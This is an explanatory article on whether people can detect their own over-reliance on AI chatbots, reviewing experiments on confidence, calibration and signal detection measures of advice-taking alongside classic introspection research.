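# Can people be trained to notice when they rely too much on AI?

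## What is over-reliance on AI, and what would it mean to detect one's own?

Over-reliance on AI means following an AI system's output when it is wrong and when one's own judgement, or a check one could reasonably have made, would have done better. Psychologists and engineers studied the problem before chatbots, in pilots and other operators of automated equipment, who sometimes stopped watching a system that nearly always worked. Now anyone with a phone can over-rely on AI, because chatbots answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, and their wrong answers tend to read just like their right ones.

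ChatGPT told Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, that he didn't need a visa for Chile. He did need one, learned this at an airport and missed his conference. The OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), an entry in that intergovernmental organisation's public monitor of AI incidents, treats the case as harm from false AI output. That is accurate, but Pollard could also have checked the answer. His whole trip depended on it, visa rules are public, and a consulate's website would probably have settled the matter in minutes.

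### Trust, reliance and the errors that follow

Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which a person ignores or rejects correct AI output that would have improved the result. A traveller who disbelieved an AI's correct answer that he needed no visa, and paid an agent for one, would have under-relied. Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the output where it is right and rejects it where it is wrong.

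All of these are behaviours. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and people can have either without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice. A hurried user may treat a chatbot the same way. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = .425, or about 18% of the variation). So if people say after a course that they trust AI less, someone still has to observe their behaviour to find out whether they rely on it less.

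Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. It can lead to commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as Pollard did, and omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. If Pollard had asked for a checklist of things to arrange and it had left out the visa, he might have ended up at the same airport without having read any false statement that he could have doubted.

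Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes call for. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a matter of attention: people doing several tasks at once attend to the manual ones and neglect the automated one. Because this neglect can be rational when the automation is very reliable, complacency is hard to establish. Some researchers infer it only when an operator has missed a failure, which Merritt and colleagues find somewhat circular. Others could compare how often people check with how often they should, but that requires working out the right amount of checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap in practice and that attention is central to both.

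### Three things a user might notice

Someone in Pollard's position could notice that the answer is false only if he knew something about Chilean entry rules or the answer contained a visible flaw.

He could also notice that he has not checked the answer. This takes no knowledge of visas, only attention to what he has just done. He could notice it at home before leaving, without knowing whether the answer is correct.

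Or he could notice that he generally defers to the chatbot, for example that he has taken its word on medicines and tax rules for a month without looking anything up. He cannot see this pattern in a single episode, so he needs to remember many of them or, better, have a record.

A person can be good at one of these and bad at the others. An editor may catch a chatbot's errors in her own field every day and never realise that she accepts everything it says on other subjects. Someone who admits to going along with whatever the machine produces has noticed the tendency, but may be bad at finding errors. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between over-reliance, a failure of judgement in a particular instance, and overdependence, a pattern of substituting algorithmic processes for one's own judgement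 and learning. Either can arise without the other.

Researchers have tried to measure the general tendency with questionnaires. Merritt and colleagues gave 475 online respondents a set of statements about monitoring automation under heavy workload. Scores on those items correlated at −0.42 with complacency in imagined scenarios, where respondents said how often they would check an automated system. Both measures were self-reports, and Merritt and colleagues name eye tracking as the stronger test. The correlation still suggests that people differ in this tendency in some stable way and can report part of it.

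Self-detection is a user's recognition that he or she is relying, or has relied, too much on AI. Noticing a skipped check or a habit of deferring is a form of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Spotting an error in the AI's output, such as a wrong visa rule, depends mostly on knowledge of the subject. Training people to recognise invented citations could therefore do a lot of good without making them any better at noticing their own over-reliance. Self-detection is harder to teach and to test than spotting errors.

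### Why one accepted error proves little

Many experiments count every wrong AI answer a person accepts as over-reliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that this grades people on luck. They imagine a task on which the human is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure and goes with the AI has decided well, even if this is the one case in a hundred thousand where it errs. They call the usual definition outcome-graded, because nobody can apply it until the result is known. It can also lead to opposite verdicts on identical decisions. For example, a loan officer might follow an AI's recommendation to approve two identical applications. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, her reliance counts as appropriate in the first case and as over-reliance in the second. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the strategy, so that reliance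 is appropriate when the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than she would.

What counts as a reason to follow or reject an AI's answer depends on the kind of errors the system makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern a person could recognise, from random errors, which don't. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average, and never to follow it if it is worse. Judging case by case helps only when something in the case or the answer indicates an error.

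The drawback of strategy-grading is that someone must estimate what the user could have expected, and the user's own estimate may be wrong. The definition at the head of this section tries to account for both the outcome and the strategy. The output must be wrong, and the user must have been able to do better with reasonable effort. Pollard's case meets both conditions. Even if ChatGPT were right about visas 95 times in 100, a 5% chance of losing a trip would outweigh the few minutes it takes to check a consulate's website. By contrast, someone who trusts a chatbot about the year a film came out, to settle an argument over dinner, has done nothing wrong even if the year is wrong.

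People trying to learn from experience can easily conclude that they should not have accepted an answer just because it turned out to be false.

### A worked example

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions alone and then sees an AI system's answer to each. The AI is right on 80 and wrong on 20. She had got 40 of the 80 wrong, so the AI offers her 40 useful corrections. She had got 10 of the 20 right, so it also offers 10 harmful ones, which would replace a right answer with a wrong one. She and the AI agree on the remaining 50 questions, and she keeps those answers. Her original answers score 50, and the AI's score 80.

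She then takes a course on the dangers of over-reliance and does an equivalent set of questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the AI merely confirmed | 40 | 40 |
| Useful corrections adopted, out of 40 | 32 | 20 |
| Harmful corrections adopted, out of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Right answers she kept against a wrong AI | 4 | 7 |
| Score | 76 | 67 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.59 | 0.52 |
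| Criterion (c) | −0.55 | +0.26 |

The course was presumably meant to reduce the number of harmful answers she accepts, and it did, though she still accepts more than half as many as before. She also rejects 12 more useful answers than before, so her overall result is nine points worse.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, a way of separating how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily she says yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice-taking. A hit is following right advice and a false alarm is following wrong advice, in both cases where it contradicts the user's own answer. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 60% about 0.25 and 80% about 0.84. Then

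d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Before training, her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 60%, so d′ is 0.84 − 0.25, or 0.59. Afterwards the rates are 50% and 30%, and d′ is 0 + 0.52, or 0.52. Her ability to discriminate has, if anything, declined. She has become more sceptical, with her criterion moving from −0.55 (an inclination to accept) to +0.26 (an inclination to refuse).

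One can check this without the bell curve. Before training, she adopted the AI's answer in 38 of the 50 cases where they disagreed. Choosing 38 at random would include 7.6 harmful answers on average, and she adopted 6. After training, she adopted 23 of the AI's answers, of which 3 were harmful, compared with 4.6 expected by chance. Both times, she adopted 1.6 fewer harmful answers than expected by chance.

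With discrimination as weak as hers, scepticism lowers her score. Useful corrections outnumber harmful ones four to one, and under the standard model the criterion that would maximise her score before training is about −2.4, which means adopting practically everything and scoring about 80, the same as the AI alone. But the course was still worth taking if adopting a harmful answer is more than four times as bad as missing a useful one, because she gave up 12 useful corrections to avoid 3 harmful ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance in this sense, as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

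The difference between 0.59 and 0.52 is too small to be meaningful. If she had adopted two harmful answers after training instead of three, d′ would have been 0.84, and the course would have looked successful. Tests of this kind usually contain few AI errors, so a single answer can change the result substantially, and d′ becomes infinite if a user catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution* recommends adding half a count to each cell to prevent infinite values, and estimating discrimination over several test items.

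The same woman's measured over-reliance also depends on how it is counted. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten of them count a user as over-relying whenever she ends up with the AI's wrong answer, even if she had the same wrong answer to begin with. By that method, the woman's over-reliance falls only from 16 cases in 20 to 13. Another ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves out questions where the AI merely confirmed the user's initial answer, and by that method her over-reliance halves.

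She would not count as over-reliant under the definition in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It sets the right level of reliance at the share of disagreements in which a perfectly rational decision-maker would side with the AI. Here that share is 80% if the questions contain enough information to tell good corrections from bad, and 100% if they contain none. Her level was 76% before training and 46% after, so even at the start she relied on the AI slightly too little, and on the wrong questions.

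Guo and colleagues also split the lost points by cause. Compared with a perfect judge, who would score 90, she lost 2 points before training because she relied too little overall and 12 because she picked the wrong answers to rely on. After training, she lost 17 points for the first reason and 6 for the second. The blind chooser's loss also falls by six points, just from adopting fewer answers, so her drop from 12 to 6 doesn't necessarily mean her judgement improved.

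Real data show the same confusion, sometimes in reverse. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the share of decisions showing appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with plain advice to 66.9% when participants also saw explanations and separate advice for each kind of input. The share rose because participants followed the AI more often and it was right in 75% of trials, not because their judgement improved.

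Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw advice without explanations kept their own right answer against wrong advice 72% of the time, and kept their own wrong answer against right advice 70% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong, but the two figures are so close that this looks more like people stubbornly keeping their own answers.

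People can also be biased toward rejecting AI advice. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, in tasks from spotting skin cancer to detecting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, which puts the average participant closer to the woman after her course than before it. Chatbot users may behave differently, since they often don't yet have an answer of their own when they ask.

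Being misled by AI does not obviously teach people to notice when they rely on it too much. A Spanish traveller, Mery Caldass, also had trouble boarding a flight after consulting ChatGPT about a visa, and said in tears, "I don't trust that anymore", as Huda Ata reports in *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral*. Her reaction is understandable, but in the terms above it is a shift of criterion, which would not help her tell wrong answers from right ones.

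### What a measure of self-detection would add

The table shows what the woman did, but not whether she knows she did it. Her scores on the first test would be the same whether she finished it aware that she had rushed through a dozen questions and just taken the AI's word, or believing that she had weighed every one.

Asking her how confident she is only partly measures whether she can detect her own over-reliance. Calibration is the match between people's confidence and how often they are right. If they are well calibrated, about 90% of the answers they call 90% certain should be correct. But if she had said before training that she was 76% sure of each of her 100 answers, she would have been perfectly calibrated and had no idea which 24 were wrong. To detect her own over-reliance, she would also have to judge how she reached each answer, which a confidence rating doesn't measure.

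A more direct test is to ask her, before she learns the correct answers, to mark the ones she took from the AI without good reason. Suppose a recording of her session shows that she tested 23 of her 38 adopted answers, by reworking the problem or opening a source, and went along with the other 15. If she marks 12 of those 15 and only 3 of the 23, she has a good view of her own conduct. If she marks 3 of the 15 and 5 of the 23, she is doing no better than guessing. As before, both hits and false alarms matter, because a user who marks all 38 catches every lapse without telling the lapses apart from the answers she tested. A course could easily teach people to do that, since admitting to over-reliance seems to be the expected response.

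It is hard to establish that she relied on AI "without good reason". Checking whether the answer was right doesn't settle this, for the reasons Fok and Weld give: most of what she took on faith will have been correct, and she should still mark it if she had no grounds for accepting it. A recording is better evidence but incomplete, because she may have known the subject and needed no source. An experimenter could plant AI answers with a flaw that a moment's reading would expose, so that adopting one is hard to excuse, or could ask for her reasons as she works. But asking may well make her more careful, in which case the test would be measuring the effect of the questions.

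The timing of the question matters too. Marking the answers afterwards shows that she can recognise a lapse when somebody asks. To save a trip to Chile, she would have to recognise it unprompted, before acting on the answer. Someone who marks the answers well afterwards but still adopts the same ones next time has the knowledge but doesn't use it, and would need different training from someone who cannot pick out her lapses at all.

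Outside the laboratory there is often no answer key either. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's output can be partly right or a matter of opinion, and that people now take such output as advice on their relationships and careers. Nobody can calculate how often such advice is right. People can still ask themselves whether they thought about the advice before taking it, and for many everyday uses that may be the only question about over-reliance they can answer.

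## How well do people notice their own over-reliance without training?

Without training, people seem to notice their own over-reliance rather poorly, but few researchers have measured this directly. Most researchers have instead asked people how confident they are in answers they reached with AI, or how many questions they think they got right, and compared these reports with how accurate the answers were. This can show whether people notice wrong answers, but not whether they know how much they relied on AI.

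### Confidence in wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked what the ball costs, most people first think 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Checking an answer takes seconds and no special knowledge, so someone who accepts a wrong one from a chatbot has usually over-relied on AI.

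In the first experiment, 121 people worked on the puzzles alone and 238 had a chatbot they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right, 25 points higher, and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong, 14 points lower (rounded to 15 in the paper's abstract).

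People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted it 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the harm, because many would have chosen the same tempting answer on their own. If those who consulted the chatbot were about as good at the puzzles as everyone else, it made them miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved in roughly 27 of every 100 cases where it misled them, and they would have got most of the others wrong anyway.

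At the end, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, against 65.3 for people without it. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident. Part of the chatbot group's extra confidence was justified, because averaged over right and wrong advice, they got about 51% of the puzzles right, against 46% for the others. If the confidence scale is read as a percentage, people were overconfident by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 with it. In the third experiment, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, the gap was about 25 points without the chatbot and 26 with it, so most of the overconfidence didn't come from AI.

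In the third experiment, people were almost equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. Still, a confidence rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds that their own answer was right.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied a more basic kind of self-knowledge in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that seldom appear in writing online so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would tend to invent an answer, and the model was wrong almost every time.

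People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically next to each question, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%. Participants in one experiment also rated their confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. But the people with AI got only about 10% of the questions right, compared with 28% for those without it.

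The disappearance of "I don't know" is weaker evidence than it seems, because these participants had nothing to lose by guessing and the AI gave them an answer to write down. The confidence ratings are more worrying, since people felt 76% sure of answers that were nearly all wrong. The AI group also answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they would have gotten right without the AI.

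### What money, feedback and time pressure changed

To test whether people notice their over-reliance well enough when it matters to them, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer. With these incentives, people who had AI consulted it a little less often and got somewhat more answers right, but they still declined only 2% to 8% of the questions, depending on the experiment.

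Under this rule, participants should expect to earn money by answering only if they think they have a better than even chance of being right. In the experiment with confidence ratings, paid participants with AI put their chance at 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed. But they mistakenly thought the AI knew about films, and on the reported rates they lost about six cents a question, compared with about one cent for paid participants without AI.

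Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback in their third experiment, which had 450 participants. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The control group got neither. The table shows how often each group adopted the chatbot's answer after consulting it. The discrimination and criterion figures are calculated from those rates using the formulas in the worked example.

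| | Control group | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.31 | 1.22 |
| Criterion (c) | −1.00 | −0.81 |
| Right answers on a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With pay and feedback, people rejected wrong answers 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%, and followed right answers slightly more often than before. Unlike the woman in the worked example, they became much better at telling right advice from wrong and only slightly more sceptical overall. These estimates are rougher than hers because nobody recorded what participants would have answered before they opened the chat.

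The last row of the table suggests how they did it. With pay and feedback, people solved many more puzzles by themselves, and someone who has solved a puzzle can tell when the chatbot's answer is wrong. They may have worked harder without becoming more aware of their reliance. Their confidence hardly changed, although they heard about every mistake immediately. They were less overconfident than the control group because they got more answers right. Shaw and Nave did not test anyone after the feedback stopped, so the experiment can't show whether people learned anything lasting.

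People were already able to check the chatbot's answers, and a modest reward got some of them to do so. But even with pay and feedback, those who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it more than half the time.

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 of 485 people only 30 seconds per puzzle. These people followed the chatbot 67.4% of the time when it was right and 72.3% when it was wrong, so they showed no sign of telling right answers from wrong ones. Without a time limit, the rates were 80.3% and 74.6%, which is not much better. People with the time limit did worse mainly because they solved fewer puzzles themselves and ran out of time on some.

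### Chatbots that fail on purpose

These chatbots failed far more often than current ones do. The one in Shaw and Nave's study was wrong half the time, and the one in Marcoccia and colleagues' study was nearly always wrong. Participants had no way of knowing this, and most had presumably used better systems and expected these to be as reliable. Following a chatbot on that basis can be reasonable even if it turns out badly, which is why Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by its outcome.

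Marcoccia and colleagues put the same film questions to three commercial models in July 2026. By their answer key, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right (83%), and all three models missed the question about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy. Someone who had consulted ChatGPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash and felt 76% sure of their answers would have been slightly underconfident. The extreme mismatch between confidence and accuracy in the experiment therefore depends on the choice of model. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

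In Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's scores by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered them by 14 when it was wrong. On those figures, access raises the average score as long as the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time and people used it in the same way, they would average 69%, compared with 46% on their own, so it would be odd to call this way of using a chatbot a failure overall.

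Rigging a chatbot to make frequent errors lets researchers study how people react to them. A chatbot that is wrong once in 50 puzzles would rarely be wrong in a test of seven, so researchers would learn almost nothing about those reactions. By making errors common, Shaw and Nave showed that people usually accept an error and feel no less sure. That result is relevant to good chatbots too, since a rare error may look just as convincing as a common one. But it doesn't show how much harm people suffer in ordinary use. These experiments also can't settle whether people would check a more reliable chatbot less, or notice its rare errors more because they stand out.

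### Overestimating one's score

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave 246 people 20 logic problems of the kind used in the US law school admission test, along with ordinary, unrigged ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Participants had to send it at least one message per problem. On average they solved 12.98 problems but thought they had solved 16.50, an overestimate of about 3.5, which the paper rounds to four. Before starting they had predicted 15.96, so working through the problems made their estimate slightly worse.

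Participants had little sense of which of their answers were wrong. Their average confidence was 82.5 for right answers and 77.0 for wrong ones. When a right and a wrong answer from the same person are paired at random, the right one has the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For 36 of the 246 people, confidence was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. In a second study with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues paid participants for accurate self-assessment and found the same pattern.

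It is tempting to conclude that these people had no idea how much they were relying on ChatGPT. But their other estimates suggest that they did have some idea:

| Problems solved, out of 20 | Participants' estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| By people without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| By participants with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| By ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |

The estimate in the first row is what participants thought they would have scored alone, and the measured score comes from an earlier sample of 3,543 people who did the problems without AI. Participants credited ChatGPT with about five of their points, more than the three and a half it seems to have added. They also thought ChatGPT would have beaten them on its own, and on average it did, by a little. They were most wrong about how good ChatGPT is at logic. Someone who overrates a tool will overestimate her score even if she knows she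 relied on it.

Overestimating their own performance may even lead people to rely on AI too little. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on personalised AI advice, cites an experiment in which people who did this under-relied on an accurate AI. The paper's own experiment therefore measures separately whether people changed their decisions and whether they recognised the AI's influence.

Fernandes and colleagues' most quoted finding is that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, but this holds for only one of the three parts of their AI literacy scale. That part, technical understanding, had a correlation of 0.21 with overestimation, which means it accounts for about 4% of the variation. The other two parts, critical appraisal and practical application, had no reliable relationship with overestimation. The scale is also self-rated, so people who generally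 think well of themselves may have rated their AI literacy higher and also guessed that they got more answers right. The finding is a reason to doubt that knowing how AI works is enough to make people good judges of their own work with it, but it doesn't show that learning about AI makes anyone a worse judge.

Choosing to ask for help may also affect how well people judge themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had people plan events such as a camping trip or a dinner party, and secretly removed an important step from the AI's advice. In their first experiment, 200 people could ask for the advice, and did so for 81% of the events. About 30% of the plans people wrote without advice included the missing step, compared with 15% of the plans they wrote with advice.

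People who are bad at planning may be more likely to ask for advice, so in the second experiment Colombatto and colleagues randomly chose which of 300 people would see it. This time they removed three steps from the advice. People who saw the advice included 18% of the missing steps in their plans, compared with 25% for people who didn't. So the advice caused omission errors, but perhaps fewer than the first experiment suggests.

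The two experiments also differed on calibration. In the first, among people who chose to ask for advice, those more confident in their own planning wrote less complete plans, and Colombatto and colleagues concluded that AI had disrupted their calibration. In the second, advice appeared at random, and more confident people wrote slightly more complete plans with or without it. If this difference is real, it would matter because everyday use is closer to the first experiment, since people usually choose to open a chatbot.

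The result from the first experiment may not show whether people notice their own reliance on AI. It only just reached statistical significance (p = .046), and even among people who declined advice, confidence had no clear relationship with completeness. People also rated their confidence before they began to plan. A confident planner who asked for advice may have scored lower because she trimmed the AI's very detailed text into a shorter plan, whether or not she noticed her reliance on it.

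Another result suggests some awareness. In the second experiment, seeing advice made people more confident in how they had planned that event. When they then had to plan another event alone, they were no more confident than people who had never seen advice. They don't seem to have mistaken the AI's skill for their own, at least not for long.

### Asking people about their reliance

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared what influenced people with what they said had helped them. They asked 278 people to consider buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Each person read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and then the other. After each step, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales, so the researchers could see how much each source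 changed their ratings.

After each product, participants ranked the sources by how helpful they had been. They ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, and one participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." But the summary had influenced participants more than the reviews in 27% to 28% of cases. In about 28% of the cases compared, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5%.

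This is closer to self-detection than any confidence rating. Wang and colleagues conclude that people relied on the summaries without recognising it, but the data don't establish that. The analysis was unplanned, and they asked about helpfulness rather than influence. A summary can sway a shopper who still finds it unhelpful because it gives no details.

The measure of influence is also biased towards whatever people read first. Suppose a shopper reads a negative summary and lowers her rating of a camera by two points. She then reads four negative reviews and leaves her rating unchanged because she already dislikes the camera. The measure attributes the whole change to the summary, though the reviews might have lowered her rating just as much if she had read them first. If she ranks the reviews as more helpful, her ranking may therefore be accurate even though it conflicts with the measure.

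People also had some awareness of what influenced them. Sources they ranked higher had tended to influence them more, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.25, and the link was about as strong for AI summaries as for reviews. A larger experiment, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), found that AI summaries on search pages also shift people's views on public issues, so the influence is not limited to shopping.

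Interviews suggest that people can know they rely on AI and still not know what they have accepted from it. *Offloading Score* (2026), a paper on measuring reliance, identified a group of software builders who relied heavily on an AI tool and remembered little of what they had built. Four of the seven who answered a survey said they knew how to do the task themselves and had used the tool out of habit or to save time, so they were evidently aware of relying on it. But two people from the group, interviewed about questions they had got wrong, said that in some cases they hadn't known the tool had added a feature. Two interviews can't show how common this is, but a general question about reliance would miss this kind of gap.

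*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025), a small study, comes closest to measuring self-detection. Its 50 undergraduate participants worked on 14 Python programming problems, each with a suggestion from a chatbot. Six of the suggestions contained a deliberate mistake, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing bracket. A student's over-reliance was the share of these six suggestions they followed. Afterwards, students rated their own conduct on four items, including whether they had accepted suggestions without understanding them and whether they had checked suggestions against what they knew.

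The self-ratings correlated with measured over-reliance (r = 0.355), so students who followed more bad suggestions tended to report more careless conduct. But the ratings account for only about 13% of the variation in over-reliance, and with 50 students the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.58. Students' trust in the chatbot afterwards was, if anything, a better predictor of over-reliance (r = 0.441) than their self-ratings. Worries about dependence that students expressed before the task did not predict over-reliance.

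Six flawed suggestions are a noisy measure of over-reliance, and noise tends to weaken a correlation, so the students may judge their own over-reliance somewhat better than 0.355 implies. But a correlation only compares students with each other. All 50 could have greatly underestimated their over-reliance and still produced the same figure, as long as those who over-relied most reported slightly more of it than the rest. Pitts and colleagues also asked about the session as a whole, so a student might correctly report accepting too much without being able to say which of the 14 suggestions he should have checked.

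## Why is over-reliance hard to see from the inside?

Over-reliance is hard to see from the inside because people often don't know what led them to their conclusions. A student who copies a chatbot's wrong loop condition into his program may remember thinking that it looked right. But he can't tell from that memory whether it looked right because he had worked through the loop or because the chatbot had presented it as the answer. Psychologists described this limit on self-knowledge decades before chatbots, mostly from experiments on students and shoppers.

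### Reporting the wrong reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

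People also credit influences that did nothing. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Many said it had just dawned on them, and fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. Those people all said the twirling weight had helped them and the moving cord hadn't.

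Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer "why" questions about themselves with general theories about what causes what. People choosing stockings cite quality because it is a plausible reason, and deny that position influenced them because it isn't. People should therefore be right about themselves when the real cause is both conspicuous and plausible. A chatbot's answer is conspicuous, which may be why the people in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment knew that ChatGPT had raised their scores. But a user may have accepted the answer because it was long, sounded certain, or was the first one she read. These reasons are less plausible, so she will probably say she accepted it because it made sense.

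Admitting to an influence doesn't prove that a person has noticed it either. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name items such as a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide for the detergent, from 10% to 20%. When asked, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. But for some items nobody reported an effect, and for others the people who reported one far outnumbered those the pairs could have influenced, in one case by more than two to one. Chatbot users who are asked whether they relied on the chatbot too much may also be guessing at what probably happened.

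These studies can't show how often people misread themselves, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics later objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one of their studies found evidence that people did have some access to those processes. The dispute is mostly about whether people know why they found something convincing. They can often remember what they did, such as whether they opened a second source before acting.

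### Why people look for bias in the wrong place

*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) describes what is now known as the bias blind spot: people tend to see others as more susceptible to bias than themselves. *The Introspection Illusion* (Pronin, 2009) explains that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward for signs of a biased motive. Most biases leave no conscious trace, so people find no such signs and conclude that they were objective.

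In an experiment by Pronin and Kugler (2007), which Pronin describes in that chapter, people took what they believed was a test of social intelligence and all learned that they had done badly. They then thought aloud about the test's quality, rated its validity and judged whether their low score might have biased the rating. Observers who saw the score and the rating thought the test-takers more biased than the test-takers thought themselves. The harsher a test-taker had been about the test, the more bias observers saw (r = 0.48), but test-takers' views of their own bias were not reliably related to their harshness (r = 0.17). Hearing a recording of the test-taker's thoughts did not change observers' judgments. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers had voiced any suspicion that they might be biased.

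With 27 test-takers, their true correlation could plausibly be as high as the observers', so the gap between 0.48 and 0.17 is weak evidence of a difference. The observers may also have been wrong, since a person who fails a bad test and calls it bad is correct. The more secure finding is that test-takers found almost nothing when they looked inward and took this as a sign of their objectivity.

A chatbot user who asks herself whether she has been too trusting may do the same. She remembers reading the answer attentively and wanting to get things right, so she concludes that she was careful. A friend who saw in her chat history that she had accepted a dozen answers about her taxes without opening a source would probably disagree. Pronin's earlier review, *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2007), also attributes the blind spot to people's confidence in their own perceptions,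 which they tend to treat as a plain view of the facts. When an answer looks true to the user, she won't feel that she is deferring to anybody.

The blind spot has exceptions. Pronin and colleagues asked travellers at San Francisco airport to compare their own susceptibility to various biases with that of other travellers there. The travellers claimed to be less biased than others in most respects, but not for biases that leave a conscious trace, such as comparing oneself in hard times with people who are worse off. Some over-reliance probably leaves a trace too. A person who pastes an AI's answer into a report because she wants to go to bed may well have a nagging sense of what she is doing, but someone who pastes it in because she found it convincing has no such feeling.

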